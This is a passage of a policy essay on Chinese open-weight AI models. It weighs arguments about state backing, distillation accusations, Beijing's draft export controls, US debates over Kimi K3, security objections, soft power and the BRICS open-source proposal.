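Much of this dispute comes from asking two different questions. Xu asks how Chinese open AI began, and he is mostly right about that. Cheung and Wang, who call Beijing's support "a calculated strategy", ask why the state backs it now. They argue that published weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the best models, and let banks and the army run those models without depending on a foreign supplier. They also accept that companies have their own reasons. Xu would not deny the state's present interest, since he calls open source a core part of its strategy for innovation and soft power. The second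 question matters more to an American official deciding what to do about Kimi K3, so Xu's history, even where it is accurate, is less useful for that decision than he seems to think.

Xu's own 2025 essay is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the movement grew up without the state. In it, he says a "top-down push" drives the exchange between Chinese universities and companies. Zhejiang University, where DeepSeek's founder studied, requires researchers who want promotion to spend time inside companies it has invested in. Funds backed by companies or the government have also replaced most private venture capital for startups. None of this requires labs to publish weights, but Xu treats their closeness to universities as a cause of their openness, and he attributes that closeness partly to official policy.

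### The charge of copying

Another objection is that the labs are giving away what they took from others. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, has many legitimate uses, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint to Congress about DeepSeek.

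Xu does not deny that distillation happened. He calls it a shortcut that some labs take, out of desperation and "probably some laziness too", because they lack good data. The three accused labs are all independent. Labs inside large companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, have less need to distil because they can use data from their parent companies' other businesses. Xu therefore rejects the idea of a national campaign and expects that ending distillation would set the independent labs back only temporarily.

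Xu noted that Anthropic had not accused any of the big companies' labs, though he allowed that they might distil too. Caixin Global reports that in June, the month he published his post, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used some 25,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is true, a lack of data can't be the only reason labs distil, because Alibaba has more data than almost anyone and, rich as it is, apparently found a stronger model's good answers worth having.

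It still doesn't follow that the state runs the practice. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls it "China's Campaign" and describes the Communist Party as pursuing every means to strengthen Chinese AI. But four companies doing the same profitable thing would look much the same from outside whether or not the state had ordered it. Evidence of official instructions, or of labs pooling what they had collected, would distinguish a state campaign from companies acting on their own.

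Distillation cannot account for everything the labs have achieved. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, and points to the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. But distillation helps explain why the labs publish their models, because a lab that got part of its training data cheaply gives up less when it releases the result for free.

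### Whether the openness will last

When Xu finished his history in March 2026, he asked whether Chinese open source would last or whether Western governments would ban it. Since then, the Chinese government has become at least as large a threat to it as Western governments are.

In May a roundtable at China's Supreme People's Court discussed a three-level scheme. Developers of basic open models would only have to file a notice, more advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay closed or inside China. In July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their best models, both open and closed.

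On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities. This is consistent with Webster's suggestion in August that officials were more likely to act over cyberattacks on Chinese interests than over dissidents using open models.

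The draft rules don't end open releases. A commentary account with ties to state television said that most AI technology would stay free to export, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to publish their models and license them abroad. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 while the rules were still pending. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, concludes that Beijing is allowing open releases for now while making clear that it can stop them. The draft was open for public comment until 15 November.

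But the draft would make it harder for a company to publish its models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the rules apply to moving the technology itself abroad, so foreigners could still use a Chinese model through a website or a paid service without any new controls. A lab would have to deal with officials before publishing its weights, but could avoid the paperwork by keeping them private. This gives a company already tempted to close its best model for revenue another reason to do so.

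Beijing can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and two of the sources for the July report said any limits might cover only future models. A foreign start-up that built its product on Kimi K3 would keep its copy but might have to pay Moonshot for access to the successor or switch to another company's model.

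## What open models do for the United States and for influence abroad

Xu started defending open models against American restrictions in October 2023, when Chinese models were still weak. Members of Congress wanted the Biden administration to restrict RISC-V, an open chip design popular in both countries, and the Commerce Department was reportedly looking for ways to limit future releases of models like Meta's Llama. Both efforts aimed to keep China from getting American technology. In *Washington Is Using China to Destroy Open Source*, published in Interconnected, Xu replied that nobody can control access to technology so widespread, and asked who would gain from trying.

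He named three winners from restrictions on open models. Companies with closed models would no longer face free competitors, and OpenAI in particular had a lot to protect, since its annual revenue had grown from $28 million to a rate of $1.3 billion in about a year. Ambitious politicians would win attention by sounding tough on China. China would gain because restrictions would make its models look better than they were and could push its government to concentrate talent and money on catching up.

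Washington did not impose the limits on models, so Xu's prediction about China was never tested. Chinese labs caught up anyway, with some help from American releases. DeepSeek, for example, built some of its smaller models on Llama. The politicians Xu mocked were right that openness would help China, but they paid less attention to what Americans gain from it, the subject of Xu's 2026 op-ed with Nathan Lambert.

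### The case for openness at home

By June 2026, officials' concern had shifted to how to keep Chinese models out of America. The government had just ordered reviews of AI models and barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced ones. Xu and Lambert feared that it might restrict open source next, on purpose or by accident. Many outlets turned their piece down, so they published it themselves.

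Xu and Lambert argue that open source is good for education, innovation and competition. The free software movement began at MIT in 1983, when universities had to deal with companies like AT&T and Xerox over even small uses of software, and students everywhere now learn on open tools. Open source also lets people try out an idea without paying large fees or risking a lawsuit, and the first version of Facebook ran entirely on it. Linux and Android gave customers an alternative to Microsoft and Apple. They see open-weight models as the only counterweight to a "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI, and they complain that Anthropic weakened its best model for people who were using it to improve other models.

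All the historical examples are about code, and the one about competition carries over best to model weights. A start-up that can switch to an open-weight model doesn't have to accept whatever OpenAI charges. But competition from free software has limits. Windows is still on most desktop PCs, even though Linux runs most of the world's cloud computers.

The op-ed also credits open source with more than $8 trillion in economic benefits before AI. This figure matches *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, but the paper estimated the cost of replacing the software. Rewriting the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4 billion. If every company that uses it had to write its own version, the total would be about $8.8 trillion. In reality, a few companies would write the programs and sell them to the rest,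 so replacing the software would cost the economy far less. The estimate also leaves out products that would never have existed without free software, which could make the true benefit larger. It covers only code, so it can't be used to value open model weights.

Xu and Lambert's remedy is "more support for open source at home", but they don't say how much money it needs or who should spend it. They also treat a limit on Chinese models as a limit on open source. Washington could ban Kimi and leave American open models alone, but in the summer of 2026 the two limits were close in practice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that there is a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. If the remedy worked, this part of the argument would weaken, because Americans would lose less from a ban on Chinese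 models.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

Xu thinks Chinese competition has already made OpenAI more open. His evidence is gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Interconnected's *From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss* lists what it shares with DeepSeek's R1. Both models have permissive licences and show all the reasoning they write before answering. OpenAI had previously hidden this reasoning, partly to stop rivals from training on it. Both companies also published some of their tools. OpenAI published a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model processes, while DeepSeek had published much more.

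These similarities are easy to check, but Xu's further claim that OpenAI would not have released gpt-oss in this way without DeepSeek is an inference. The timing supports it. Within weeks of R1's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. The licence is weaker evidence, because many companies use Apache 2.0. The visible reasoning is weaker still, because when people run a model on their own computers, those computers produce every word of the reasoning, so the maker can hardly hide it. Xu also says that people want to see each step an AI agent takes on their behalf, which would explain the visible reasoning without DeepSeek.

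The release did not close the gap with China. Xu later added that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had found gpt-oss to be the most capable American open-weight model, though less capable than DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Nearly a year later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) still described powerful American alternatives to Chinese models as "limited at best". One of its sources described a push to warn companies about Chinese models and encourage American open ones, rather than ban the Chinese ones.

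### The security objection

Xu and Lambert call open-source AI "the most secure and privacy friendly path" because a company can run an open model on its own machines without sending its data to anyone else, and because many engineers can fix bugs in the software around the model and train out unwanted behaviour, such as censorship. The first reason is sound, and it matters a good deal to a bank or a hospital. The second applies better to the software than to the weights, because nobody can find faults in the weights by reading them.

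Both reasons concern the user's safety, while critics worry more about everyone else's. An engineer who can train censorship out of a model can also train out its refusal to help with a cyberattack. The maker of a closed model can cut off an abusive customer or fix a fault for all users at once, but nobody can recall open weights once others have downloaded them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which proposes an American policy for Chinese models, attributes the alarm over Kimi K3 to its combination of skilled coding, open weights, low cost and lack of guardrails.

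Testing can show how urgent the danger is. On 23 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart reported that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This finding supports Xu and Lambert, who concede only that open models near the frontier are "worth monitoring".

The two institutes finished their test before Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, while the release could still be stopped. Similar delays would make it possible to test every powerful open model before release. But no American or British law required Moonshot to wait, or to withhold the weights if the result had been bad.

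K3 scored below other frontier models, but a weaker model can still be useful to an attacker, particularly if it is cheap and its maker can't cut off access. The test also covered only K3, and a later open model may score higher.

### The fight over Kimi K3

K3 came out on 16 July, and within days American officials were discussing restrictions again. Axios reports that the government had considered four measures the year before:

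- putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, the trade blacklist that had hit Huawei;
- an official security advisory to discourage companies from using their models;
- an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- rules against Chinese open models under the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains.

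Officials who worried about stifling innovation killed all four. But some of them had since left, among them the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan.

The dispute followed the lines Xu had described in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. In OODA Loop's *Mark Zuckerberg says US should not ban Chinese AI*, Meta's founder warns of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage. Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended open models in his first post on X, and an industry letter on the subject followed on 27 July.

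The defenders of open models had money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Google, whose executives also opposed restrictions, rent out computers to run them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. He may well be right, but a security argument can be correct even if a company profits from it, so the evidence on what the models can do matters more than the companies' motives.

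The Decoder reports that the administration set aside a ban and other harsh measures, at least for the summer, and turned to making American models more competitive, which is roughly what Xu and Lambert had asked for. In early August the White House adopted a framework that lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. The framework states that it does not restrict open models after release. This is odd from a security point of view, because nobody can recall an open model once it is out, yet the early review covers only closed models, which their makers can still withdraw.

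The framework did not settle what to do about Chinese models, a question Axios called "far from resolved". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table" for companies that stole American technology through distillation.

### Why a contract is easier to ban than a download

If Washington does act, Moonshot's new licence will make its task easier. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and export-control expert, has argued that courts might not let the government ban the use of weights that anyone can download. They could treat a download as a transfer of "information", which is exempt from some controls. An American cloud company could download the earlier Kimi K2 and sell access to it without a deal with Moonshot.

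Most such companies need a contract to sell access to K3, and Interconnected explains that this gives the government something to forbid. The Commerce Department can use the ICTS rule, a little-used power, to block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and it is hard to argue that a revenue-sharing contract isn't a transaction. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, the contract would clearly count as doing business with Moonshot.

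In 2023 Xu wrote that restricting open source "cannot be done", and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* likewise calls a ban on downloadable weights nearly impossible to enforce. That is true of a model that fits on a laptop, but K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and few companies have the machines to run it. The government could cut off many users by stopping American hosts from selling K3, even if it left downloaded copies alone. A large company that runs K3 internally could keep using it, while the start-ups that Xu and Lambert most want to protect would suffer most.

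### Whether free models win influence

Xu also argues that a country gains influence abroad by giving technology away. In March 2025, Interconnected's *Has American Soft Power Peaked* compared open source to films and food, which attract foreigners to a country without pressure. DeepSeek had just spent a week publishing its tools and was charging as little as $0.55 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 cost $150. Xu thought DeepSeek was winning over developers everywhere, which would matter more in the long run than leading on benchmarks. Developers who know a model well build tools for it and recommend it to others, and its technical conventions can become standards, as American rules for the internet did.

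Stanford HAI finds that Chinese open-weight models have matched or even overtaken their foreign rivals in adoption, and ChinaFile has published a piece titled *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls releasing such models an overlooked Chinese soft power strategy in War on the Rocks.

But soft power means getting what you want through attraction, and download counts don't measure that. The same count can include a student trying a model once, a company building its product on it, and an automated system fetching the files repeatedly. Even wide adoption may not bring influence. American start-ups use Chinese models every day, yet the US government threatened the models' makers with sanctions. The models' popularity gave Moonshot some protection, because American companies that profit from open models lobbied against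 a ban. But those companies were defending their own businesses, and there is no sign that they would support Beijing on anything else.

People who use a Chinese model don't necessarily absorb Chinese politics from it. In January 2025 Xu asked DeepSeek and Qwen models about political events in China in 1989 and whether Xi Jinping was a good president. Both models answered both questions when he ran them on his laptop. On the companies' own websites, DeepSeek refused both and Qwen answered only the first. On Nebius, a cloud company with data centres in Europe, Qwen answered both, while DeepSeek refused the first and answered the second in the style of Chinese state media.

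Xu concluded that the censorship happens in the cloud services, and that Western companies should download the models and run them elsewhere. DeepSeek's behaviour on a European cloud doesn't fit this conclusion well, and Xu admits that his test, which took less than an hour, was not systematic. But if he is even partly right, openness helps China's engineers more than its propagandists, since foreigners can use the technology without the censorship.

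Xu distinguishes popularity from power. In the 2025 essay, he expected countries that are afraid to fall out with Washington to adopt American models even if their programmers preferred cheaper and more open ones. He also warned that China would not automatically gain the soft power America lost, because a country has to earn it.

### Sovereign AI and the BRICS proposal

Many governments want sovereign AI, meaning AI they can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier. According to BRICS Policy Center's *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the members of BRICS, a group of 11 countries that includes Brazil, India and China, generally combine self-reliance with open cooperation. Open-weight models suit this approach because a country can keep its copy even if it falls out with China. For the same reason, the models give China little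 leverage. Beijing could not switch off a Kimi model running on Brazilian computers, though it could delay Brazil's access to the next version.

Independence also costs money. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* points out that K3 is more expensive than earlier Chinese open models, which is a burden for poorer countries. Jordan Schneider, the host, replies that the price won't matter once the weights are out. That is true only for a country with enough computers to run them, and a country that rents the computers abroad still depends on a foreign supplier.

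China has tried to use its models' popularity in diplomacy. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which promotes open-source collaboration, according to IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*. On 13 September, at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi Jinping said China would lead an "open-source zone" for AI (Euronews, *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'*, 2026). The plan includes joint work on large language models and training programmes, and was the first of five proposals listed in Raj's *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (2026). Xu seems to take the plan seriously, since he titled a post in Interconnected "Don't Sleep on the BRICS AI Open Source Community".

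The summit's joint declaration did not explicitly endorse Xi's idea, according to BISEP's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*. The leaders had adopted the declaration on 12 September, the day before Xi presented the plan (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*), so the omission is weak evidence of what the other members think. India's position is more informative. India used its own AI summit to propose a path between Washington and Beijing, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026), and it can use Chinese weights without joining a Chinese-led community.

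China can try again when it hosts the next BRICS summit in 2027. By then the other members will know better whether Beijing still lets its labs publish their best work. BISEP notes that official Chinese commentary in September favoured restricting access to the most powerful features of AI models. If China withheld those features, the other members would have less reason to join, since they can already download the rest.
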